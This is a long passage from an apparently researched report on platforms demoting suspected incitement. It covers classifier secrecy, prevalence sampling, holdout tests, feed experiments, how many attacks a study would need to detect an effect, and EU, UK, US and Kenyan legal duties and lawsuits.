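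The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules themselves. After the Board's decisions on the sword post and the drill track, Meta published the threat and context signals it looks for in veiled threats. An author who reads these signals can rephrase a threat, but can't change the fact that the target is a child or stop the target from reporting it. People who want to stay within the rules, such as musicians, also need to know where the limit is.

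Keeping a classifier secret also protects it less than it seems to. Shen and colleagues showed that outsiders can build a working imitation of a closed detector from its outputs. A demotion system reveals less because it doesn't return a score for each post. But immediate notices of demotion would give evaders some of the same information. A platform could delay notices for accounts that seem to be testing the system, though any innocent authors among them would then have to wait to appeal.

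Researchers' best reply is that outsiders can't find mistakes in settings they can't see. Becker and colleagues had to reconstruct the original study's thresholds because the paper didn't state them. They found that six of the 120 texts in one experiment had counted as evading OpenAI's filter before anyone altered them. Thresholds also affect who gets wrongly flagged. With the thresholds Becker and colleagues chose for the best overall F1, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 others, including a sentence by someone who was glad to be gay, a problem the original study didn't have.

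A company can publish its rules, the size of its penalties and how often it makes mistakes without publishing the words it looks for. It could share the more sensitive material only with verified researchers who agree to use it responsibly, as de Kock and colleagues do with their models and data.

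## Testing whether demotion works

Even if a platform keeps its classifier up to date, it still has to test whether demotion works. It could measure how often people see violating posts, how users behave online, what they believe, and whether anyone gets hurt. Each of these is harder to measure than the one before. Companies routinely measure views but publish few of the results. Independent researchers have run large experiments on behaviour and attitudes. The only studies of offline violence are observational, such as those of the Facebook outages and the German law on hateful posts.

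### Sampling what people see

Platforms estimate prevalence by labelling a sample of views. Facebook (2019) compares this to air-quality stations, which test samples of air for pollutants. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one, so the estimate falls when demotion reduces the views of violating posts.

According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls*, the company's samples cover the parts of its apps that account for more than 90% of views, but they don't include every language. In the last quarter of 2021, violence and incitement made up 0.03–0.04% of views on Facebook and 0.01–0.02% on Instagram.

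At Facebook's rate, 10,000 random views contain only three or four violations. A platform can find more by sampling risky posts more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. In an invented example, the posts with the highest scores receive 1% of all views. Reviewers label 5,000 of those views and find 150 violations (3%). They also label 5,000 views of other posts and find one violation (0.02%). The estimate is then

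0.01 × 3% + 0.99 × 0.02% ≈ 0.05%

The reviewers found 151 violations, whereas a plain random sample would have contained about five. But the single violation among the low-scoring posts accounts for two fifths of the estimate, and a second would have raised it to 0.07%. Because veiled threats tend to score low, this method measures open threats much more precisely than veiled ones.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more refined version that Pinterest runs every day. A post's chance of being sampled depends on its views and risk score, and the prevalence estimate corrects for that chance. If the classifier gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. A language model labels the sample, people check some of its labels, and the system alerts an employee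 when prevalence shifts by more than a set amount in a week.

Labelling errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. If r is the labeller's recall and f its false positive rate, Dobi and colleagues' optional correction is

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

Suppose true prevalence is 0.035%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. Measured prevalence is then about 0.13%, and most of that is false positives. If demotion halved true prevalence, measured prevalence would drop by only 12%. The correction works only if the platform knows f very accurately, so it is safer to have people check every view the model labels as a threat.

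### Comparing with a holdout group

Prevalence can fall because the news is calmer or because the platform removed more posts. To isolate the effect of demotion, the platform needs a *holdout*, a random set of users or posts that it exempts from demotion. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes delaying enforcement on a small subset of violating content by at most 28 days.

Exempting some users from demotion shows how it changes one person's feed. If 1% of users see the post about the suspect's brother at its normal rank, the platform can compare how often they and everyone else see it. But the other 99% rarely see the post, so it gets fewer comments, which lowers its rank for the exempt users too. The comparison therefore probably underestimates the effect of demotion. Exempting whole posts avoids this problem, because an exempt post can gather comments and shares from everyone.

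Neither test requires a huge sample of views. Demotion directly affects only flagged posts, so reviewers can label a few thousand of those, and the platform can get their view counts from its logs.

### The ranking fault of 2021–22

Facebook accidentally created something like a holdout when some of its demotions failed. Its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in October 2021. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which drew on a leaked internal report, the feed was distributing posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation instead of demoting them. Views of their posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The surge subsided after a few weeks but kept recurring until engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. During that time the system also failed to properly demote probable nudity, probable violence and Russian state media.

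The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all feed views to possible risks. Joe Osborne, a Meta spokesman, confirmed the fault but described five episodes with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics" and no meaningful long-term effect. He said the fault did not affect posts that qualified for deletion. TechHQ quotes him as saying it affected very few views, because the overwhelming majority of posts are not eligible for demotion. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a fault can affect the ranking of half of all views even if few of those views involve posts that should have been demoted.

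The Verge clarified after publication that the 30% rise in views applies only to accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation. The article has no figure for violent posts. If demotion had failed completely for the misinformation accounts, a 30% rise would mean that it normally cut their views by 23% (1 − 1/1.3). But 30% was the peak, and the fault may have disabled only part of the penalty, so 23% is a poor estimate of what demotion achieves.

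Meta's public figures could easily have hidden a similar rise in threats. Prevalence could have risen by a quarter, from 0.031% to 0.039%, and still been reported as 0.03–0.04%. Short surges will be even harder to spot now that Meta reports twice a year instead of quarterly. The fault had existed since 2019 without a noticeable effect, which suggests that a platform should check directly whether each penalty is reaching the ranking system rather than wait for harmful posts to surge.

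### Experiments on behaviour and attitudes

Researchers can test changes to a feed without the company's help by using a browser extension that alters what volunteers see after the platform sends it. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 742 people installed such an extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid text that a classifier predicted more than 30% of people would call toxic. Over six weeks, this removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies that group would have seen and lowered the average toxicity of what remained by 73% compared with the control group.

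The posts and comments that people in that group wrote also became less toxic, by an average of 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This may be partly because people can't answer insults they haven't seen, but that would still be useful in a thread about the brother, where each angry comment attracts more. However, hiding a post is a stronger measure than demoting it, and most toxic posts are rude but don't incite anyone.

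The change might also cost a platform advertising revenue. Participants in the experiment spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer adverts there. They spent 22% more time on a set of other websites, mostly social media, where the extension hid nothing. A company's own data would not show how much hostile material people were reading elsewhere.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues came closer to testing demotion. They recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives the details. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved posts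 with at least four of these attitudes far down some participants' feeds for a week, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added such posts to other participants' feeds.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys inside the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. The changes had no significant effect on time spent on X or on reposting. The nearly symmetrical results are encouraging, but a 91% cut is very deep, and a mild penalty would presumably have a smaller effect.

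The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months and assigned 9,386 people to normal feeds or to one of five new ranking systems on Facebook, Reddit and X. On average, the new systems narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on X rose by 0.32, so a less hostile feed does not always reduce engagement.

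One of the five systems promoted constructive posts, and another did the same but also demoted toxic ones. Only the second significantly reduced hostility between parties, but the two did not differ significantly from each other, so the reduction can't be confidently credited to demotion. A system that only added news from reliable outlets did about as well as the one that demoted toxic posts.

None of these experiments measured violence. Stray and colleagues came closest by asking about support for partisan violence, and they found no significant effect. Demotion could still affect violence itself, because a survey average would barely move if demotion kept one person in 10,000 from attacking someone. A small shift in how people feel about a party also wouldn't show that fewer of them will attack anyone.

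Earlier experiments that researchers ran with Meta, including one that minimised reshares, found no effect on polarization, but their control group may have been unusual. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out that Meta introduced 63 emergency measures for all users around the 2020 election. By one estimate, these cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. A test during a crisis measures only what demotion adds to the other emergency measures, and that may be much less than demotion would achieve alone.

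### How many attacks a test would need

An experiment that assigns individual users to feeds with or without demotion can't measure whether demotion prevents an offline attack, because users in both groups live in the same town and could join the same crowd. The platform has to assign whole towns or regions instead.

Suppose it randomly divides a country's towns into two halves with equal numbers of expected attacks, and demotes suspected incitement in only one half. Let n be the expected number of attacks in the control half and d the proportion by which demotion reduces them. On average the halves then differ by dn attacks. If attacks happen independently, the standard deviation of that difference is √((2 − d)n). An 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level requires a difference of about 2.8 standard deviations, so

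n = 7.84 × (2 − d) / d²

For a 10% fall, n is 7.84 × 1.9 / 0.01, or about 1,500. Germany had 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in the roughly two years that Müller and Schwarz studied, or about 15 a week in each half of the country. At that rate, a test would take this long:

| Fall in attacks | Attacks needed in the control half | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,100 | 8 years |
| 10% | 1,500 | 23 months |
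| 20% | 350 | 5 months |
| 30% | 150 | 10 weeks |
| 50% | 47 | 3 weeks |

Even a 10% fall in attacks would be a lot to expect from demotion. If posts on the platform contributed to one attack in five, and demotion prevented a quarter of those, attacks would fall by 5%. A test that counted only the 534 assaults among the German incidents would need about 12 years to detect a 10% fall.

Attacks are not independent either, because one riot can produce many in a night. If attacks always came in groups of three, the test would need three times as many. Effects also spill over between towns when people read posts from elsewhere. If a quarter of the relevant posts people see come from the other half of the country, a true effect of 10% appears as a difference of about 5%, and the number of attacks needed roughly quadruples. With both problems, the German test would take more than 20 years.

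### Staggered rollouts and near misses

A company is unlikely to run such a test for decades, but it can learn something each time it introduces a new classifier or a stronger penalty. In a *staggered rollout*, regions receive the change one at a time in random order. Each month, the platform compares regions that already have the change with regions that don't yet have it. Permanent differences between regions matter less because the platform observes each region before and after the change, and comparing regions within the same month accounts for national events.

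The platform has to introduce the new classifier to regions in random order. Companies tend to start where they expect violence, and attacks will often fall after an unusually bad month even if the classifier does nothing. If some regions are too dangerous to wait, the platform can introduce the change there immediately and randomise the rest. The regions should also be large and share few groups and followers, which limits spillover but leaves fewer regions to compare.

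Counting events that happen more often than attacks would shorten the test. If police recorded ten credible threats for every attack, and demotion reduced both by 10%, the German test could reach 1,500 threats in ten weeks. The test could also count other near misses, such as when police disperse a crowd outside someone's house or a family moves out after threats.

Threats reported to police are a risky measure on their own, because demotion can reduce reports without making the target any safer. The platform should prefer events that police learn about in other ways, such as an emergency call from the brother's house. It should also check older records to see whether places with more near misses, such as crowds that police dispersed, had more attacks. Otherwise it might show that demotion reduces the number of such crowds without learning whether it reduces beatings.

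### Whether it is right to withhold demotion

Meta writes that it puts the community's safety first in its holdouts, which it limits to 28 days. That limit may be reasonable for spam, but it offers almost no protection against a post calling people to gather that same night.

The expected harm depends heavily on the size of the test. The invented platform's classifier flags 99 posts a day that will contribute to violence and about a million that won't. If the platform exempted a random 1% of flagged posts from demotion, about one dangerous post a day would keep its full reach. If demotion would have prevented violence in one such case in ten, a 28-day test would allow about three extra acts of violence and spare about 280,000 innocent posts from demotion. A one-day test would still exempt about 10,000 posts, enough to measure the effect on views, and would allow an expected 0.1 extra acts.

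The strongest argument for testing is that nobody knows whether demotion prevents violence, while wrong demotions certainly restrict innocent people's speech. Medical trials withhold a treatment under similar uncertainty, but their patients agree to take part, as did the people in the browser experiments. Someone a post might endanger has not agreed to the test and may not use Facebook. A platform should therefore never exempt a post from demotion when it names a target together with a place or time. It should also let independent reviewers approve the test and stop it.

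Often the platform can test demotion without withholding it from a control group. Posts that score 0.21 and 0.19 are nearly alike, but if the threshold is 0.20, only the first is demoted. A jump in views, reports or hostile replies at the threshold then shows the penalty's effect, at least on posts that score near it. This works if the penalty is fixed, but not if it rises gradually from zero. A staggered rollout is also easier to defend when a company has too few reviewers to launch a classifier in every region at once, because some regions would have to wait anyway.

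### A minimum test plan

A platform that demotes suspected incitement should do at least the following:

1. Every day, compare the penalty each flagged post should have received with the one the ranking system applied, and alert an engineer if they differ.
2. Estimate prevalence every week from a sample of views, with extra samples for languages and regions at risk. Reviewers who know the place should label part of the low-scoring sample, because veiled threats are most likely to be there.
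3. Measure the cut in views by comparing posts on either side of the threshold. If that is impossible, use a one-day holdout that excludes posts naming a target with a place or time.
4. Have reviewers label a random sample of demoted posts, and report how many views the penalty cost violating posts and innocent ones.
5. Track threatening replies, user reports and the hostility of what people write next. Ask a panel of consenting users which other platforms they turn to.
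6. Introduce each major change in random order across regions where waiting is acceptable. Before starting, publish the outcomes, the length of the test and the smallest fall in violence it could detect. Pool results with other companies, since one rollout will rarely involve enough attacks.
7. Decide in advance what result would end or weaken the demotion. For example, the company might drop a penalty that cuts views of confirmed threats by less than 20%, or one that costs innocent posts more than ten views for each view of a threat it prevents.

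## Meeting legal duties and outside scrutiny

Most of that plan is voluntary, but EU law requires the largest platforms to assess their risks, undergo audits and tell authors about demotions. British law requires less, and American law mostly protects a company's freedom to rank posts as it chooses.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. Meta, X, TikTok and Google run platforms of this size, and the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of these platforms in August 2026. According to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, these companies must assess the systemic risks that their services, including their algorithms, create in the EU. Such risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to public security or human rights. The companies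 must then reduce the risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. The fine for a breach can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Demoting incitement is one way to reduce the risk of violence, though the Act doesn't require it. Wrong demotions threaten freedom of expression, so a company has to assess both risks.

Smaller platforms also have duties to individual users. When a platform demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or in breach of its terms, Article 17 requires it to notify the author by the date the demotion starts. The notice must give the facts behind the decision, the rule or law concerned, the part automation played and the ways to challenge the decision. Article 17 leaves little room for delaying notices to accounts that seem to be testing the classifier, even though delay might be a sensible defence against evasion.

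The duty to give notice seems to cover demotions based on predictions, although the words "on the ground that" leave room for argument. If the post about the suspect's brother scores 0.6, Meta could argue that it only suspects a violation and has not found the post incompatible with its terms. But that suspicion is still the reason for the penalty, and the Act's preamble includes hidden demotion in the duty. Content-neutral limits probably require no notice, because they involve no finding about any particular post.

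Authors have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't decide complaints by automation alone. Authors can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decisions aren't binding. The Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely manner but sets no deadline in hours, so a wrongly demoted post calling for calm may be restored too late to help.

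A Dutch court has applied these rules to a hidden restriction. In October 2023, X made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find after its system wrongly linked one of his posts to child sexual exploitation. The Amsterdam District Court ruled in July 2024 that X had breached the DSA by failing to give him proper reasons. In a parallel case under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision that significantly affected him. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, is more cautious, saying that a recommender system's choice of what to show someone may count as such a decision, notably when the consequences are serious. Other courts may not follow the Dutch one because, as Peers notes, EU case law has not settled whether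 individuals can enforce the DSA themselves.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023. The database holds billions of entries. Each lists the type of restriction, the ground for it and whether the platform used automation, so anyone can count the demotions a company reported under a heading such as violence.

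In the database, "visibility restriction" includes removing a post, disabling access to it, limiting it by age and labelling it, as well as demoting it. Quoting the total for visibility restrictions as the number of demotions would therefore greatly overstate how many posts were demoted.

Even with the right count, outsiders can learn little about how well the system works. If a company reports 1,000 demotions for violence one month and 2,000 the next, people may have posted more threats, or the company may have lowered its threshold or replaced its classifier. The entries do not include the posts, the classifier's scores or the views each post lost.

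The data also have errors. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and compared them with the companies' transparency reports. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, X's most of all, and that the form did not fully suit what platforms needed to report. The Commission has since standardised the transparency reports. This should make comparisons easier, but it can't show whether a particular demotion was right.

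### How the EU has enforced the Act

The Commission issued its first decision against a company in December 2025, fining X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not let users explain their side or supply evidence. That would be a serious defect in appeals over veiled threats and jokes, where the user's explanation may decide the case.

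In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation of X to cover the risks from X's recommender system, including the switch to one based on Grok. It had opened the case in 2023, partly over illegal content that spread after the Hamas attack on Israel. A decision on that part could show how much a platform must do to stop its ranking from spreading incitement. X's 2025 fine offers little guidance because it concerned advertising records, researchers' access and misleading account verification.

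### How Ofcom narrowed its proposal

Britain came close to recommending a stricter measure than demotion for everyone. In June 2025, Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) proposed that platforms should not recommend material to users if there were indications that it might be illegal, "unless and until it has been reviewed". The regulator argued that recommender systems can worsen the spread of illegal content, especially in a crisis, citing the riots after the Southport murders.

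The version that Ofcom announced on 16 November 2026 is much narrower and keeps action before review only for children. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) recommends that certain services "take action to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds". Murray, the minister responsible, told Parliament that day that the measure would protect children from *suspected* illegal content while it is assessed.

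Ofcom describes protecting children as the main theme of the package. It had already stepped up its scrutiny of TikTok and YouTube in May 2026 because they had failed to set out how they would make their feeds safe for children (Ofcom, 2026).

Restricting the measure to children makes wrong flags less harmful. If a platform wrongly flags a news report about a threat, it can still recommend the report to adults, so the author loses only the children in her audience. But the restriction also removes most of the measure's value against riots. A platform could fully comply and still show every adult in the city a recommended post calling for an attack on a mosque. Ofcom's separate crisis protocol covers some of that gap, but only while a company judges that there is a crisis.

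The measure has to go through the same parliamentary process as the crisis protocol, so it can't take effect before 2027. Ofcom also plans to consult in spring 2027 on technology that detects a wider range of harms. In the present package, it recommends tools for finding new images of child sexual abuse and copies of known abuse or terrorist material. Matching copies doesn't detect a newly written threat, so the consultation will matter more for incitement if it covers threats.

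Ofcom's codes are not mandatory, but the law treats a company that follows all the relevant measures in them as having met the corresponding duty, according to a UK government memorandum. Most companies will probably follow the codes for that reason, even where their classifier is poor.

#### Which posts the British law covers

Ofcom (2025) told a parliamentary inquiry that the Online Safety Act requires services to protect users from illegal content, and to protect children from harmful content as well. The post about the brother might be illegal if the writer meant to encourage an assault. If the writer wanted only an angry protest, a platform would have no duty under the Act to keep the post from adults, however dangerous the crowd might become.

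British users have weaker protection than EU users against hidden demotion. They can complain when automated tools give their posts lower priority, but only on the ground that the platform used the tools in a way its terms did not allow or foresee. Platforms have no general duty to tell users that their posts have been demoted, so most people will never know they have grounds to complain. The Open Rights Group's *Online Safety Act consultation on livestreaming, content scanning and takedowns* also criticises the law for requiring companies only to "have regard to" freedom of expression while exposing them to heavy fines for failing on safety, which gives them a reason to restrict too much.

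Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, reports that the Act's supporters find Ofcom slow and too averse to risk, while critics object that its design leads companies to remove too much. Both complaints could be fair. Ofcom has to consult, gather evidence and respect human rights law before it acts, which takes time, but companies may still respond to a slow regulator by deleting whatever looks doubtful.

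### Why American law protects ranking

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, including speech by companies. In 2021, Texas passed a law that banned large platforms from "de-boosting" posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida passed one that restricted the hidden demotion of political candidates. Because lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to them in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) without striking down either law.

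The majority nevertheless explained why the Texas law was unlikely to survive as applied to Facebook's Feed. A platform that chooses and orders posts according to its own content standards produces its own expression, as a newspaper editor does. Demoting suspected incitement fits this description well. The majority did not decide whether the same protection extends to an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. Meta's Feed uses both content standards and engagement predictions, so demoting a threat under those standards has clearer constitutional protection than ranking it higher because users are likely to engage with it.

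A US law copying the EU's duty to notify authors might not survive a First Amendment challenge. The Texas and Florida laws also required platforms to explain individual decisions, and the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider whether this requirement would unduly burden the companies' expression. In a related case, an appeals court sided with X in 2024, and California then agreed not to enforce the parts of its transparency law that made companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism.

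### Lawsuits over attacks in America

Families of people killed in attacks have sued platforms over how they rank posts. Most have lost because of Section 230, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users write. The main dispute is whether recommending a user's post is part of publishing it or a separate act by the company.

In 2023, the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their algorithms recommend. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that platforms had aided the group by recommending its material. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, partly because the algorithms had matched that material to users in the same way as any other content. A platform with a violence classifier is in a slightly different position,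 since its logs may show that it gave a post a violence score of 0.95 and recommended it anyway. A lawyer could use that record as evidence that the company knew of the danger, but would still have to overcome a Section 230 defense.

In 2015, the white supremacist Dylann Roof murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston. The daughter of the church's pastor, who was among the dead, sued Meta, arguing that Facebook's design had helped to radicalise Roof by showing him extremist material. In February 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *M.P. v. Meta* that sorting and displaying users' posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 protected the company. It also found that the complaint did not plausibly show that Facebook had caused the murders. One judge disagreed in part and would have treated some recommendations as Facebook's own conduct. The Supreme Court later declined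 to hear the case.

Another federal appeals court had already reached the opposite conclusion. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's For You feed had shown her. The court reasoned from *Moody* that Section 230 does not cover a feed that is the company's own expression, because the law protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. The ruling let the mother's claim go ahead without deciding whether TikTok was liable. The case also involved a child who harmed herself, so a court would have to consider a longer chain of causes if a reader had attacked someone else.

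In 2022, a gunman murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. The victims' families sued several platforms, arguing that their addictive designs had fed him racist material. A New York trial judge let the claims proceed, but an appeals court dismissed them in July 2025 by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protects the platforms if recommending a post counts as publishing, and that the First Amendment protects them if it counts as their own speech.

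The majority's argument goes too far if it means that a company can never be liable for its own speech, because people can be liable for threats, fraud and incitement. But American law defines incitement narrowly. The speaker must intend to cause imminent lawless action, and the speech must be likely to produce it. A ranking system that raises the post about the brother because it predicts the post will draw comments would hardly meet that test. The two dissenting judges treated the claims as defective product design claims, which may be the more promising argument for families. The families would still need to prove that the design caused the attack.

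### The cases over Ethiopia and Myanmar

The Kenyan case is the closest to a direct legal test of demotion. In October 2021, Facebook users accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Ethiopia, of supporting rebels and posted details of where he lived and worked. His son Abrham reported the posts. Gunmen followed the professor home that November and killed him. Facebook took down one of the posts only after his death.

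In December 2022, Abrham Meareg, the researcher Fisseha Tekle and a Kenyan legal group sued Meta in Nairobi, where Facebook's moderation for the region was based. They want a restitution fund of about $1.6 billion, more moderators for African languages, and the kind of emergency demotion of violent content that Facebook used in the United States around the attack on the Capitol. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction. The High Court disagreed in April 2025 and allowed the case to proceed, but it did not rule on whether Facebook had contributed to the killing.

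If the case reaches a full hearing, Meta's logs could show what no outside researcher can determine, including who saw the posts, how high Facebook ranked them and whether any classifier had flagged them. The logs might not identify the killers or show what the killers had read. The claim about reports is easier to prove. A warning from a target's own son is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score, and a company can act on it without forecasting violence.

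Rohingya refugees brought a larger claim in California in December 2021, seeking more than $150 billion. They accused Facebook of amplifying hatred before and during the Myanmar military's campaign of mass killing and expulsion in 2017. They asked the court to apply Burmese law because it has no equivalent to Section 230. A federal judge dismissed the suit because they had filed it too late, without deciding whether Facebook's ranking had contributed to the violence. Facebook had conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Such an admission can support a moral claim to compensation even if it does not prove that a particular post led to a particular attack.

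### When human rights law allows demotion

Human rights treaties bind states, but companies also have a responsibility to respect the same rights under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Meta has committed to doing so. A restriction on speech must pass tests of legality, necessity and proportionality and serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights.

*Legality* means that people can find the rule and foresee how it applies. It helps that Meta publicly says it demotes likely violations, but an author who doesn't know about a demotion can't tell whether the company followed its own rule. This is the best argument against hiding demotions. Secrecy also makes government pressure harder to detect. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to officials' contacts with platforms because the people suing could not trace the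 restrictions on their posts to those contacts. When a demotion is hidden, the author may not even know that the post was restricted.

*Necessity* requires that the post has a real connection to the harm and that no milder measure would work as well. The human rights case for demotion is strongest here, because the brother has rights to life and security, and removing the post would restrict its author more than demoting it. But if everyone likely to attack him could still see the post, demotion fails this test because it restricts speech without protecting anyone. The platform should then have the post reviewed at once and remove it if it breaks the rule.

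*Proportionality* compares the harm to speech with the protection gained. Halving a post's reach for one evening is easy to justify if the post directs a crowd to someone's house, even if the author turns out to have meant no harm. Repeatedly halving the reach of everything people write about a war is much harder to justify.

Telling the author that her post was demoted would usually satisfy the first test without weakening the protection, because the post stays demoted while she appeals. A short delay in notifying her may be reasonable when the notice would help someone organise an attack that night. EU law has no clear exception for such delays. It probably should have one, if the platform records the delay and an auditor can check it.

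### What outsiders can check

| Question | Who can check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Did the platform demote this post? | The author, in the EU | The company may not treat the demotion as one that requires notice |
| How many posts did it demote? | Anyone, for the EU | Inconsistent entries |
| How many demotions were wrong? | Auditors, regulators and approved researchers | They need the posts and reviewers who understand them |
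| How many views did a demotion cost? | The same people | Only the company has the ranking logs |
| Does the classifier work in Amharic? | Mostly the company | EU and British duties concern risks to people in those places |

Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. They could ask for a random sample of demoted posts, with each post's score, the size of its penalty and its views before and after the demotion. A platform can ask for changes if a request would endanger its security or trade secrets, and it would probably object to sharing exact thresholds. Researchers don't need the thresholds to measure wrong demotions, because a sample with rounded scores would be enough.

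Auditors can see more, but the company chooses and pays them. They check whether the company met its legal duties, which is different from judging whether 1,000 posts were threats. A company might pass because it has a procedure for measuring its classifier's precision, even if that precision is poor.

Regulators, unlike researchers, can require platforms to report on their moderation. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) records that in October 2026 X sent the British regulator the first of its quarterly reports on how it responds when users report suspected hate and terrorist content. These reports can show whether X ignores users' warnings, but they are less useful for judging demotion by classifier, which often happens before anyone has reported the post.

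People in Ethiopia or Myanmar can use almost none of this. The DSA covers risks in the EU, so a platform could satisfy every European auditor while its Amharic classifier missed most threats. An auditor in Europe could test that classifier on Amharic posts that people in the EU see, and the results would be of some use to Ethiopians too. But the sample would usually exclude the posts that matter most, which come from a town where a crowd is gathering.
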